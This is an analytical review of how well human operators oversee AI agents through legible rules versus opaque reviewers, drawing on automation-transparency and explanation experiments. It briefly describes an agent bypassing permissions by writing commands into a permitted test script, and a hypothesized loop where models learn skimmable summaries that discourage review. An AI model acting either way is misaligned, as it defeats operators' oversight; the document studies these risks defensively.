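People also overrate their understanding of mechanisms. Rozenblit and Keil (2002) named this the illusion of explanatory depth. As *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts, they asked people to rate, on a 7-point scale, how well they understood how 48 items such as zippers and can openers work. Participants then wrote step-by-step causal explanations of four items, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, and read an expert's explanation. Their ratings fell after they tried to explain the items. The overestimate was larger for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta. Researchers have since also found the illusion in experts and children.

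One possible cause, discussed in *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing*, is that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing how its parts produce its behaviour. An administrator who adds and removes deny rules every week could easily make this mistake. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that people may also mistake knowledge they could get from a search engine or an AI for their own. If so, an operator who can ask a chatbot to explain a policy file may feel no need to work through it.

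Legibility is still useful despite the illusion, because trying to explain something tends to show people that they understand it less well than they thought. *Broad effects of shallow understanding* (Meyers et al., 2023) found that explaining even an unrelated phenomenon can expose the illusion. The twenty-action prediction test similarly shows operators where they have misunderstood a rule, and they can then reread the rule to find the mistake. Operators can take the same test with an opaque reviewer, but rereading the criteria may not improve their next score much.

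Rules that are simple individually can also be hard to predict in combination. Suppose one rule lets an agent edit any file in a project folder, and another lets it run the project's test script without asking. Each sounds harmless, but together they let the agent run almost any command, because it can first write the command into the test script. Twenty rules form 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three, which is more than anyone will check by eye. Knowing how a safeguard works therefore helps an operator predict its failures only if the operator understands the whole set of rules, which becomes less likely with each added rule.

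### A weaker rule with a good operator, or a stronger reviewer alone

Operators may judge a legible safeguard more accurately and still be safer with an opaque one that performs better. Lee and See distinguish trustworthy automation, which performs well, from trustable automation, which people can trust to the right degree. The best performance sometimes requires algorithms that are very hard to understand. They suggest that simpler, less capable automation may be better in some circumstances, but do not specify which.

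A legible rule can make up for stopping fewer dangerous actions than an opaque reviewer if the operator catches enough of the ones it misses. In an invented example, an agent attempts 100 dangerous actions and a legible rule stops 60. The operator knows the rule's gaps, watches for the actions it doesn't cover, and catches half of the remaining 40, which brings the total stopped to 80. An opaque reviewer with nobody supervising it would do better if it stopped 90 and worse if it stopped 70.

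If the rule stops a share *L* and the operator catches a share *h* of the rest, the total is

*L* + *h*(1 − *L*).

With *L* at 60%, the operator must catch 75% of the remaining actions to match the better reviewer, but only 25% to match the worse one. So the comparison depends on how good the reviewer is and how much a well-informed operator catches.

The example is partly unfair to the reviewer, because the rule's operator spends time watching and the reviewer's operator does not. If the 70% reviewer's operator spent the same hours on spot checks and caught a third of its 30 misses, that total would also reach 80. But this operator would have to search everything the reviewer approved, with little idea of where the misses are likely to be.

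The example also favors the reviewer by holding the number of dangerous attempts fixed. An operator who thinks the 90% reviewer stops everything may give the agent riskier work. If dangerous attempts double to 200, 20 would get through, the same number as with the rule and its operator, so miscalibrated trust would cancel out the reviewer's performance advantage.

An operator can also use both safeguards. The rule misses 40% of dangerous actions and the weaker reviewer misses 30%. If their failures were independent, both would miss 12%, and the pair would stop 88 of the 100. *R-BED* gives bounds for controls whose failures may be related, which here put the share that both miss between zero and 30%. The pair could stop between 70 and 100 actions. At the low end, the rule covers none of the actions the reviewer misses, so using both stops no more than the reviewer would alone.

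### Whether monitoring erodes the skill it needs

The operator's 20 catches depend on someone who stays alert and knows the work. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, a paper about process plants and flight decks, gives reasons to doubt that such operators will be available for long. People recall knowledge efficiently when they use it often, and they learn how a process works by controlling it and seeing the results. An expert who has only monitored a process for a long time may therefore have become a novice again. Bainbridge suspected that the automated plants of the time relied on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have.

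People lose attention sooner than they lose skill. Bainbridge cites vigilance research, which found that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour when very little happens on it. Making them keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. Also, when an organisation automates a decision because human judgement isn't good enough, it then asks a human to judge whether the automated decision is acceptable, and practice cannot fix this problem.

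In the example above, if the operator's catch rate falls from a half to a quarter, the legible rule's total drops from 80 to 70 and its advantage over the weaker reviewer disappears. Bainbridge still argued that if a person must monitor the details of a computer's decisions, the computer has to use methods and criteria the person can follow, at a speed the person can keep up with, even when this is technically less efficient. Otherwise, an operator who disagrees with a decision cannot trace where the disagreement began.

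*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) applies the argument to AI agents with the phrase "oversight degrades the overseer." Agents produce plans, commands and explanations faster than people can review them, so people fall back on shortcuts, such as assuming that an agent will do what its plan describes. They also practise the underlying work less. The paper describes a possible feedback loop in which developers treat quick approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, and the model learns to write confident, easily skimmed summaries that make careful review even rarer.

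They also argue that better explanations and fuller logs would not be enough, because reading an explanation critically takes the abilities that heavy use of agents wears down, and the explanation may be wrong or lead the reader to settle on an opinion too early. If those abilities do decline, a safeguard could be legible when an operator installs it and much less legible a year later, even if its text hasn't changed. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, and much of the paper's evidence on lost ability comes from self-reports and from other tasks, including an early study of brain activity in people who wrote essays with AI.

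One reply is that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. Mitchell and colleagues answer that a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas a person using an agent has to authorise its actions while keeping track of a plan in progress. Another reply is that better-aligned agents will need less oversight. Mitchell and colleagues consider this unproven, and warn that training on the preferences of inattentive users could make the problem worse.

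Lee and See's review contains two further replies. The first is that operators who seldom check a reliable system may be weighing the time and effort of checking against the chance of failure, so a missed fault does not by itself show complacency. The second is that lost vigilance can be partly recovered. In one flight simulation, ten minutes of manual control substantially improved people's later detection of automation failures. Bainbridge had earlier proposed a short period of hands-on control in every shift, with simulator practice where that was impractical. Mitchell and colleagues recommend breaks, rotation and regular work without AI. These measures take up some of the time that people hoped to save by automating.

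The erosion argument also applies to some legible safeguards much more than others. An approval prompt can be readable and still stop nothing once the person answering it no longer reads it. A deny rule enforced by ordinary code needs a person's attention when someone writes or changes it, and in the example it still stops 60 dangerous actions however little the operator watches.

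## Laboratory experiments on showing operators how automation works

If operators who know how a safeguard works can predict where it will fail, then showing people more about how an automated system works should help them tell its good decisions from its bad ones. Human factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, have tested roughly this prediction since about 2014. Their experiments vary automation transparency, which is how much a display shows about what a system is doing, why, and what is likely to happen next. Most of the systems tested give advice or control vehicles, and hardly any are safeguards, so the experiments provide mostly indirect evidence about whether making safeguards legible helps operators.

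### How the experiments work

In a typical experiment, participants decide whether to follow automated recommendations, a fixed share of which are wrong. The researchers vary how much of the automation's reasoning appears on the display and count how often participants accept good advice and reject bad advice. In other experiments, participants supervise a robot or an industrial plant and step in when something goes wrong, or they only watch.

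Many researchers use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in a 2014 report for the US Army Research Laboratory, to decide what to display. Situation awareness means noticing what is going on, understanding it and anticipating what comes next, and the model has a level of information to support each. *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency* (Bhaskara, 2017) describes the levels and reviews the first five experiments on this kind of transparency. In one, by Mercado and colleagues, participants chose between two plans for sending uninhabited vehicles, such as drones and robot boats, on a mission.

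| Level | What the display shows | Example from Mercado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The system's current state, goals and proposed action | Search sector A1 with the friendly boat |
| 2 | The reasoning, including constraints and trade-offs | How speed, coverage and vehicle capabilities favour this plan |
| 3 | Predicted outcomes and their uncertainty | A note that the effect of fog on speed is uncertain |

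A display at one level usually includes everything from the levels below. Chen and colleagues thought an operator short of time might want only the proposed action and its likely outcome.

When Mercado's participants saw only the plan, they accepted about 76% of correct recommendations and rejected about 55% of incorrect ones. Adding the reasoning raised these figures to 87% and 67%. Adding notes about uncertainty left acceptance almost unchanged, at 89%, but raised rejection to 81%. These results fit the argument for legibility, since participants caught more mistakes when they could see where a recommendation was uncertain.

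More information did not always help. In a convoy-routing experiment by Wright and colleagues, people accepted fewer bad suggestions when the display gave the reason for a suggested detour. When the display also gave the time of each report, most of that improvement disappeared, apparently because the times made the advice harder to interpret.

### Where transparency helped and where it did not

*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 experiments in safety-critical settings, about half of them military. The benefits of transparency depended on what participants had to do. Those who responded to the automation's proposals generally judged them more accurately when they saw more of its reasoning, and without extra mental effort. Those who supervised the automation and could intervene also tended to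 do better. Results for those who only monitored it showed no clear pattern, partly because few of those experiments measured performance.

People who answer an agent's approval prompts are much like the participants who judged proposals, while those who leave an agent running and occasionally look at its action trace are closer to the participants who only monitored. The evidence is weakest for participants who only monitored.

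How the display presents the information also matters. Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. In the first two, the displays showed what the automation was doing next to the components it controlled, and operators responded faster to disturbances and noticed more deviations in the process. In the third, an automated agent took the whole plant through a cold start. Operators who had separate screens showing the agent's activities noticed fewer deviations than operators without them. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that operators struggled to watch both the plant and the agent, and that the extra screens drew their attention away from the plant. An action trace in its own window might distract an operator in the same way.

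Some of the apparent benefits also depend on how researchers measure them. In one experiment, transparency improved awareness when researchers paused the task to ask factual questions, but not when participants rated their own awareness. Such ratings may capture people's confidence more than their knowledge. In another experiment, airline pilots who saw more of a flight planner's reasoning checked its proposed diversions less, which saves time but lets any bad diversions through. The review did not cover trust, so its evidence of better performance doesn't show that operators' trust became better calibrated.

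Van de Merwe and colleagues could not combine the 17 results statistically because the papers reported them too unevenly. Two meta-analyses, which pool results into an average effect, seem to disagree. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) cites one, by Sargent, Walters and Wickens (2023), among the reviews that link transparency with more accurate use of automation and no increase in time or workload. In the other, *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency*, Rajabiyazdi pooled measures of task performance from ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves performance on average.

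The results probably differ partly because the studies measured different things. Accepting and rejecting advice correctly is only part of performing a whole task well, and the results from the nuclear operators show that a display can reveal more about the automation while making the rest of the job harder.

The other likely reason is statistical. Rajabiyazdi's conclusion concerns the average across all comparable studies, and that average is hard to pin down when the effect varies from one setting to another. Suppose ten studies find an average benefit of 0.3 standard deviations, and each study's estimate has a standard error of 0.3. If the true benefit is the same everywhere, the standard error of the average is

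0.3 / √10 ≈ 0.09,

and the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.1 to 0.5. If the true benefit also varies between settings with a standard deviation of 0.5, the standard error is

√((0.3² + 0.5²) / 10) ≈ 0.18,

and the interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.66. The average benefit is the same, but it no longer rules out zero. So Rajabiyazdi's result is not evidence that transparency is useless. It is a reason to doubt that any particular transparent display will help until someone has tested it.

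### Good advice accepted more often, bad advice caught no more often

Researchers at the University of Western Australia have run a series of experiments in which participants choose the better of two vehicles for a mission. Each vehicle has scores for travel time, fuel use and how easily others could discover it. The importance of each score varies by mission, and hazards on the route, such as storms, alter the scores. An automated aid called the Recommender proposes one vehicle as Plan A, and the participant accepts it or picks Plan B.

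The most transparent display shows a chart of the Recommender's calculations, including every hazard used in them. If a storm was left out of the calculations, its symbol is missing from the chart, and a participant can find the mistake by comparing the chart with the map. Few real systems, and very few explanations of machine-learning models, are this easy to check.

Tatasciore and colleagues had 131 students complete 200 missions each, half with the full charts and half with a display that showed little more than how the Recommender weighted the scores. The Recommender was right 75% of the time in both halves.

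| Measure | Low transparency | High transparency |
|---|---|---|
| Correct advice accepted | 86% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected | 72% | 73% |
| Time to a correct decision | 11.7 seconds | 10.7 seconds |
| Trust in the Recommender, from 1 to 5 | 2.41 | 2.60 |

In 100 missions, with 75 good recommendations and 25 bad ones, these rates give about 82 or 83 correct decisions with low transparency and 86 or 87 with high transparency. Nearly all of the gain comes from people accepting good recommendations they would otherwise have rejected, since they accepted about 7 of the 25 bad ones at both levels.

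Tatasciore and colleagues nevertheless report that people became better at telling good advice from bad. Signal detection theory, a standard way of analysing such choices, shows how both can be true. Let *H* be the share of good advice accepted and *F* the share of bad advice accepted, and let *z* convert a proportion into standard deviations on a normal curve. Sensitivity, the ability to tell the two apart, is

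*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*),

and bias is

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)],

where a more negative value means a stronger tendency to agree. Averaged over participants, transparency raised sensitivity from 1.81 to 2.15 and moved bias from −0.25 to −0.39. Participants discriminated better and also became readier to agree. For good advice the two changes add up, whereas for bad advice they cancel out. Someone relying on a safeguard cares most about the mistakes that get through, and on that measure the more transparent display achieved almost nothing.

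About half of the participants also saw a label with each recommendation. "Highly confident" meant that the Recommender was right 90% of the time, and "somewhat confident" meant 60%. The labels were accurate, and the researchers explained beforehand what they meant. Participants rejected 74% of bad advice with the lower label but only 64% with the higher one, and they accepted more good advice with the higher label. These gains and losses roughly balanced out, so the labels did not improve overall performance. The 64% is a rough estimate because each person saw only ten bad recommendations labelled "highly confident", but these are the errors an operator would least expect.

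An earlier experiment by McGuirl and Sarter found that confidence information helped pilots avoid following bad advice about ice on the aircraft. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that the pilots' aid was right only 25% of the time when its confidence was low, so a pilot could do well by always disagreeing with low-confidence advice. With an aid that was right 60% of the time at low confidence, this strategy would reject more good advice than bad.

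In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023), Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues gave 193 people an automated Recommender that was reliable on either 65% or 90% of missions. Everyone saw its final scores, but only half saw how it had calculated them. Accepting good advice counted as a success only if the participant also correctly judged whether the Recommender's information was accurate, so lucky agreement was less likely to count. Seeing the calculations raised the success rate from 88% to 94% and cut the time taken to make a correct decision from 18.0 to 13.5 seconds.

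Showing participants the Recommender's calculations made practically no difference to how often they rejected its bad advice when it was generally reliable. They rejected 65% of the bad advice with the calculations and 67% without them. When the Recommender was less reliable, participants who saw the calculations rejected 76%. Gegoff and colleagues suspect that people looked at the calculations less closely when the aid was usually right. The researchers did not track eye movements, so they could not rule out that people looked at the calculations but failed to understand them.

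Participants reported more trust in the more reliable Recommender (3.14 out of 5) than in the less reliable one (2.30), and what the display revealed made no difference. They learned after every mission whether the advice had been right, so they could estimate reliability from the track record without understanding the system. Operators of a safeguard seldom get such feedback about its misses, and legibility is supposed to solve that problem. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether those operators need to understand a safeguard to trust it appropriately.

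In a further vehicle experiment, *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), a message told participants to take their time and check the display carefully whenever their trust seemed inappropriate. The message did not improve accuracy, but greater transparency did. This result is useful because organisations often tell people to be careful, which takes little effort.

Adding information isn't enough either. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (2025), extra information improved people's performance only when it came with a recommendation, although they studied it more closely when it didn't. Tatasciore and colleagues describe a 2021 vehicle experiment, led by Bhaskara, in which transparency even made people less likely to reject bad advice and worse at telling good advice from bad.

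All of these displays explain individual decisions as they happen. *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) comes closer to the situation of an operator who reads a safeguard's rules before relying on it. Before a simulated ship-navigation task, the experimenters told participants which features of the traffic an imperfect decision aid used. Participants then followed the aid more and performed better. This does not show that they had learned to anticipate the aid's errors, because following an aid more often improves results whenever it beats the person's own judgement.

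### An Army study that favours opaque displays

Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*, recommend that Army aircraft use opaque displays by default. They tested 24 Army aviators, who averaged about 2,600 flight hours each, on watching warning lights, answering radio calls, keeping a moving circle on a target and balancing fuel tanks, all at the same time. When the estimated workload became too high, automation either offered to take over a task (a voluntary handoff) or took it over without asking (a forced one). The opaque display showed only the switches, and the transparent display added a panel with the workload estimate and the thresholds for a handoff.

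Vogl and colleagues conclude that the panel increased workload, harmed multitasking and made aviators worse at anticipating events, but most of the averages in their report are in the opposite direction.

| Measure | Opaque, forced | Opaque, voluntary | Transparent, forced | Transparent, voluntary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anticipating events (0 to 1) | 0.21 | 0.36 | 0.72 | 0.54 |
| Understanding the situation (0 to 1) | 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.57 | 0.82 |
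| Multitasking efficiency | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.76 | 0.83 |
| Warning-light score | 63.8 | 66.6 | 67.6 | 67.3 |
| Self-rated workload (0 to 100) | 61.1 | 61.8 | 62.2 | 59.9 |

Aviators anticipated events better, multitasked more efficiently and scored slightly higher on the warning lights with the transparent display than with the opaque one. Workload ratings did not differ reliably between the two displays. Understanding was the only measure on which results were better with the opaque display.

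Vogl and colleagues probably made the mistake when they combined the measures into single scales. They had reversed the performance scores so that higher numbers meant heavier workload, but they appear to have read high values on the combined scale as good performance. Whatever the cause, the averages do not support a general recommendation to hide the automation's workings.

The report's case for voluntary handoffs is better. Aviators scored clearly higher on understanding when they controlled the handoffs. But this evidence is weaker than it looks, because one of the test questions was which tasks had been automated in the previous round, and people who make the handoffs themselves are likely to remember them.

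Transparency had no reliable effect on trust, but the type of handoff affected how closely aviators watched the automation. With voluntary handoffs, they spent 12% to 14% of their viewing time on the fuel task while it was automated, compared with 18% to 33% when handoffs were forced. Vogl and colleagues interpret this as better-calibrated trust. However, the automation performed equally well in every condition, at about 80% on the fuel task, and the share of time aviators left tasks to it did not differ reliably between the two kinds of handoff. The study also does not establish how closely operators should watch a system that is 80% reliable.

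### Whether the added trust was warranted

Tatasciore's students also trusted the Recommender more when they could see its calculations, although its advice was right exactly as often. They caught no more of its mistakes, which weakens the argument that the extra trust was justified because a system is safer to use when its mistakes are easier to spot. They were also rating their trust in the Recommender itself, not how safely they could use it. The ratings alone can't show which level of trust was closer to the right one.

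In *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance*, Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues (2003) had students look for a camouflaged soldier in pictures of terrain with the help of an automated detector. Students who saw the detector make errors came to distrust it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why it might err restored their trust and made them rely on it more. This corrected a mistake when the detector was reliable, but the explanation also raised trust and reliance when they were unwarranted.

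An explanation can therefore make errors seem reasonable without helping anyone predict them. For example, an operator who knows that an automated reviewer sometimes mistakes a vague remark for consent may feel reassured but still can't tell which remarks it will misread. To calibrate their trust, operators need information that separates the cases a system handles well from those it handles badly, which a general account of why errors occur may not provide.

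There is some evidence that trust based on understanding has better effects than trust based on a track record. In *The reliability and transparency bases of trust in human-swarm interaction*, Hussein, Elsawah and Abbass had 32 people work with a simulated swarm of robots whose reliability and transparency varied. According to a summary in *Using fNIRS to Identify Transparency- and Reliability-Sensitive Markers of Trust* (Eloy, Doherty and colleagues, 2022), trust that came mainly from reliability was associated with greater reliance and fewer rejections of the swarm's recommendations, while trust that came from transparency was associated with more correct rejections.

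This agrees with Mercado's experiment but conflicts with the Australian ones, in which transparency did not help people reject bad advice. Mercado's notes may have helped because they pointed out a specific doubt, such as the fog, whereas the Australian participants had to find discrepancies between a chart and a map themselves. The difference could also arise because Mercado's participants initially rejected only 55% of bad advice, so they had more room to improve.

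Eloy and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 19 pairs of students worked with an automated teammate to decide where to place crime-prevention resources. The teammate's reliability and transparency both affected trust. Gegoff's finding that trust depended on reliability alone therefore doesn't hold in every setting.

### From advisers to safeguards

A person must accept or reject each recommendation from an automated adviser, but a safeguard mostly works without human input. When an automated reviewer wrongly allows an action, the operator usually sees neither a recommendation nor a chart to compare with a map. The operator therefore has to decide beforehand which kinds of action to leave to the safeguard, which requires predicting how it will handle future cases. Hardly any of these experiments measured such predictions. Bhaskara noted in 2017 that none of the first five experiments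 had tested whether transparency gave people a more accurate mental model of the system.

The participants differ from real operators too. In 12 of the 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, they were students or other people without expertise in the task, and the samples ranged from 10 to 176 people. A student who has used the Recommender for two hours won't have the habits of the railway signallers mentioned earlier, who work with their automation every day. Experienced operators might need a display less because they can already predict the system, or it might help them less because they have stopped looking at it.

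The largest gap is in how often the automation fails. The Recommender was wrong on a quarter of Tatasciore's missions, so each participant had 50 failures to learn from. The safeguard in the earlier example fails once in 100,000 actions, so a session of 200 actions would contain a failure about once in 500 sessions. Researchers use high failure rates because they need enough errors to analyse. But Gegoff's participants who saw the calculations accepted more of the bad advice as the Recommender became more reliable, up from 24% to 35%. If that trend continues at the low failure rates of a good safeguard, a transparent display will give operators the least protection against those rare failures.

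## Experiments on readable models and explanations

The displays in most automation experiments explain one decision at a time, whereas reading a safeguard's rules should tell an operator how it will treat any action, including actions nobody has tried yet. The nearest laboratory equivalent to such rules is a predictive model simple enough to read in full. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues gave several groups the same predictions and varied only how much of the model each group could see.

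### A readable model and its mistakes

Participants estimated the prices of apartments in New York City with help from a formula. One version used only the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and the other used eight features. The two versions gave the same rounded price for almost every apartment. Some participants saw the formula, in which each bathroom added $350,000 and each square foot added $1,000. Others had a black box, which showed them the apartment's features and a price but not the formula.

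Participants practiced on ten apartments, learning the real price of each, and then worked through twelve more. For each of these, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then gave their own estimate. The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model, and its results differed across the three main measures.

People who saw the two-feature formula guessed its predictions most accurately, so this model was the most legible of the four. Those who saw the eight-feature formula guessed less accurately than anyone else, including people with a black box.

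People who could read the two-feature formula followed their model's predictions no more closely than people with the eight-feature black box did. On ordinary apartments the model was more accurate than they were, so on average they would have done better to copy its predictions.

The last two apartments tested whether people would notice the model's large errors. One had a single bedroom and three bathrooms, and the model's price was far too high because of the extra bathrooms. People who could see the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. The other was a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. People who could see the formula estimated its price less accurately than people who used the model without seeing the formula, and people with no model did best.

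A second experiment, with 750 people and prices typical of the whole United States, gave much the same results. In a third, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before they knew there would be a model, and those who then saw the formula corrected its errors about as well as the rest. In a fourth, some of the 800 people saw a message pointing out the odd combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Without the message, people who saw the formula again corrected the errors less, but the difference essentially disappeared when the message was shown.

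Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues were able to foresee these errors by reading the formula. They saw that it would overvalue extra bathrooms and designed the traps accordingly. But they had time to study the formula and were looking for weaknesses, whereas the participants were busy pricing apartments. An administrator who reviews standing rules before switching an agent on is more like the researchers, while a user who answers an approval prompt in the middle of other work is more like a participant.

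### What data scientists misread

Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, watched 11 data scientists at a large technology company examine a model that predicted income from US census records. Each used one of two tools. One showed a generalized additive model, which adds up a separate effect for each input, so anyone can plot each effect separately. The other, SHAP, explains a black-box model's prediction after the model has made it, by giving each input a share of the credit.

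The researchers had built six common problems into the exercise. In one, they replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners with 38, so the model's predictions spiked at that age. Only four of the 11 participants questioned the spike. One participant wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems, yet rated their confidence in understanding the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Several trusted the tools partly because they were popular and publicly available.

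In a follow-up survey of 197 people with machine learning experience, about half saw charts with scrambled labels, which made the least important inputs look like the most important. These people had less confidence in the model than those who saw the correct charts, but rated it just as ready for deployment. About two thirds of all respondents gave it a favourable deployment rating. Roughly half could not say what the charts' score axis measured, and no more than 6% described it accurately for any type of chart.

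The readable model did have some advantages. People using it read the charts more accurately than people using SHAP, and scrambled labels made them more doubtful of the model. The tools also drew their charts differently, so the model's structure may not be the only reason for these results.

In a later experiment, reported in *Interpretability Gone Bad*, Kaur, Conrad and colleagues (2024) asked 119 practitioners questions about a dataset and a model. Those given explanatory charts spent about a fifth as long as those with ordinary tools, and their answers were 17% less accurate. The researchers had hoped that interactive tools would encourage careful thought, but these tools took more mental effort and still led to inaccurate answers. Experience with machine learning did not prevent these problems, although in the 2020 survey more experienced people had been slower to recommend deployment.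 People who answered accurately tended to be less confident and more sceptical. An organisation that asks its engineers whether they feel they understand a safeguard may therefore get the most reassuring answers from those who have examined it least closely.

### Explanations that make people agree

Explanations can raise people's scores without helping them spot mistakes, by making them agree more often with an AI that is more accurate than they are. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the AI and unaided people were about equally accurate. More than 1,600 participants judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered questions from a law school admission test.

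On the beer reviews, people scored 82% alone and the AI scored 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence scored 89%, and those who also saw an explanation scored 88%. On all three tasks, no style of explanation, even one written by a person, did significantly better than the confidence figure. On the beer reviews and law questions, people who saw the reasons for the AI's answer did worse on the questions the AI got wrong.

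Book reviews were an exception, because the same kind of explanation improved people's accuracy by about 5% when the AI was wrong. Bansal and colleagues suggest that the AI's mistakes on these reviews were obvious to most people, who then learned to rely on it less. The researchers also found that presenting the case for the runner-up answer whenever the AI was unsure made people agree with it less, but did not significantly improve their accuracy, because it is easier to doubt an answer than to find a better one.

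### Making people think first

Another approach is to change when people see advice. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested cognitive forcing functions, which interrupt quick acceptance and push people to reason. From pictures of meals, 199 participants picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a similar-tasting replacement. A simulated AI gave them advice that was wrong in about a quarter of cases. In the forcing designs, participants had to decide before seeing the advice, wait 30 seconds for it, or click to request it.

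| Measure | No AI | Explanation shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient found, all questions | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient found, AI wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |
| AI's wrong ingredient and replacement both accepted | – | 30% | 26% |

Forcing helped people find the right ingredient when the AI was wrong, but it recovered less than half of the accuracy they had lost by having the AI. The drop in overreliance was not statistically significant when the researchers counted the whole decision, including the replacement. People who trusted the AI more did worse on the questions it got wrong, and the designs that reduced overreliance most received the least favourable ratings. On average, people who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more.

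Later research casts doubt on how reliably forcing works. In a 373-participant study described in *AI Watchdog* (2026), three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations on judgements of psychiatric patients' risk of violence, particularly among people who do not enjoy effortful thinking. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), which extends the idea to the plans an AI makes before starting work, warns that too much interruption can overload people and worsen their performance. A user who already approves 97% of prompts may not tolerate a 30-second wait on each.

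### Warning people about a model's limits

People who won't examine each case can instead be told the system's weaknesses in advance. Ventura and colleagues did this in their October 2025 experiment on skin lesions. They gave each of the 418 participants one of five introductions to the AI. The most candid one included examples of confident and unconfident predictions, and showed that slightly rotating, blurring or brightening a photograph could greatly change the AI's answer.

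Compared with an introduction without examples, this warning affected calibration on the case-by-case ratings, but only against some benchmarks. Whether the examples showed confident or unconfident predictions made no difference. People could learn from the warning that the AI was fragile, but not which of the 15 predictions to doubt.

The set of cases people saw accounted for about 31% of the variation in how well calibrated their trust was, and the introduction for about 3%. Ventura and colleagues conclude that people noticed differences in the quality of the predictions. That conclusion is doubtful because most of the calibration scores measure the distance between a person's rating and the AI's performance on the cases that person saw, so the scores would differ between sets of cases even if the ratings did not. The set of cases accounted for only about 6% of the variation in the ratings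 themselves.

### Why people accept wrong advice

Researchers have offered three main explanations for these disappointing results.

Information overload could explain the results of the apartment experiments. People did worst when they saw the eight-feature formula, and seeing the formula was no longer a disadvantage when a message pointed out the odd layout. But the message also made checking easier by telling people where to look, so its effect doesn't show that overload was the only problem.

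People may instead treat an explanation as a sign of competence, without weighing what it says. This is consistent with the review experiments, in which people agreed with wrong answers, and with the data scientists' faith in popular tools. In Rehman's survey, people who reported more trust in an AI also tended to believe that their trust was well matched to its performance, which suggests a related danger. However, the scrambled charts lowered people's confidence in the model, so they were not responding only to the presence of a chart.

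The third explanation is that checking often takes more effort than it seems worth. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues, 2022) tested this in five experiments with 731 people, who had to say which of four exits led out of a maze. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right about 80% of the time. Its explanation was a highlighted path, which passed through a wall whenever the suggestion was wrong.

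The highlighted path did not measurably reduce overreliance in small and medium mazes, but it did in large ones, because following the path was much less work than solving the maze. Written directions ("left, up, right") were tedious to check and worked no better than no explanation. They also did not increase overreliance, as would be expected if people took any explanation as a sign of competence. Raising the bonus for a correct answer from 1 cent to 50 cents also reduced overreliance. When the path turned blue after crossing a wall, nobody accepted a wrong answer, although only 15 people saw that version.

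The effort required for checking accounts for more of the evidence than the other two explanations, but effort alone is not enough, since practitioners worked harder with interactive tools and still gave wrong answers. The maze explanations succeeded because they made checking both easy and conclusive, as a path that crosses a wall is certainly wrong. A highlighted word in a beer review does not allow such a conclusive check.

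### From a predictive model to a safeguard

The simulation result applies best to safeguards, because predicting what a model will output resembles predicting what a safeguard will block. It suggests that operators will predict the effects of a short set of rules better than those of a long one, and that publishing a long one may not help them at all. But someone can predict a safeguard's verdicts without noticing which of them are dangerous. The people who were best at predicting the two-feature formula's output were also among those who corrected its worst errors least.

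The overreliance results carry over less directly, for much the same reasons as the automation results. The AI gave advice on every case, and in experiments where researchers set its error rate, it was wrong 16% to 35% of the time. Participants in the review experiments also learned after each answer whether it was right.

A good safeguard fails far less often, which changes what checking is worth. Let *q* be the chance that a decision is wrong, *d* the chance that a check reveals the error, *V* the loss this would prevent and *c* the cost of the check. Checking pays when

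*q* × *d* × *V* > *c*.

In the maze task with the 50-cent bonus, *q* was 0.25, so even a perfect check was worth at most 12.5 cents. Suppose a safeguard fails once in 100,000 actions and each failure costs $50,000. A perfect check of one action is then worth 50 cents, which pays for 30 seconds of work by someone earning $60 an hour. Few people could properly review an agent's command in that time, so an operator who skips such checks may be acting sensibly.

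Reading a rule can be better value because its cost does not grow with the number of actions. If the same operator spends twenty minutes on a rule, the cost is $20, or 0.02 cents for each of 100,000 actions. The reading is worth the money only if the operator can work out from the text where the rule will fail, as the researchers did with the apartment formula. Participants in these experiments weren't asked to do that, so the results don't show whether ordinary operators could.

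An automated reviewer offers no such text, only broad criteria and sometimes a reason for a verdict. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) argue that developers should stop using after-the-fact explanations to win users' trust and have experts test the systems instead. In their view, a model with a fully faithful explanation would no longer be a black box, so any explanation of a black box is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. They exempt models that are readable by design, which would include a simple deny rule.

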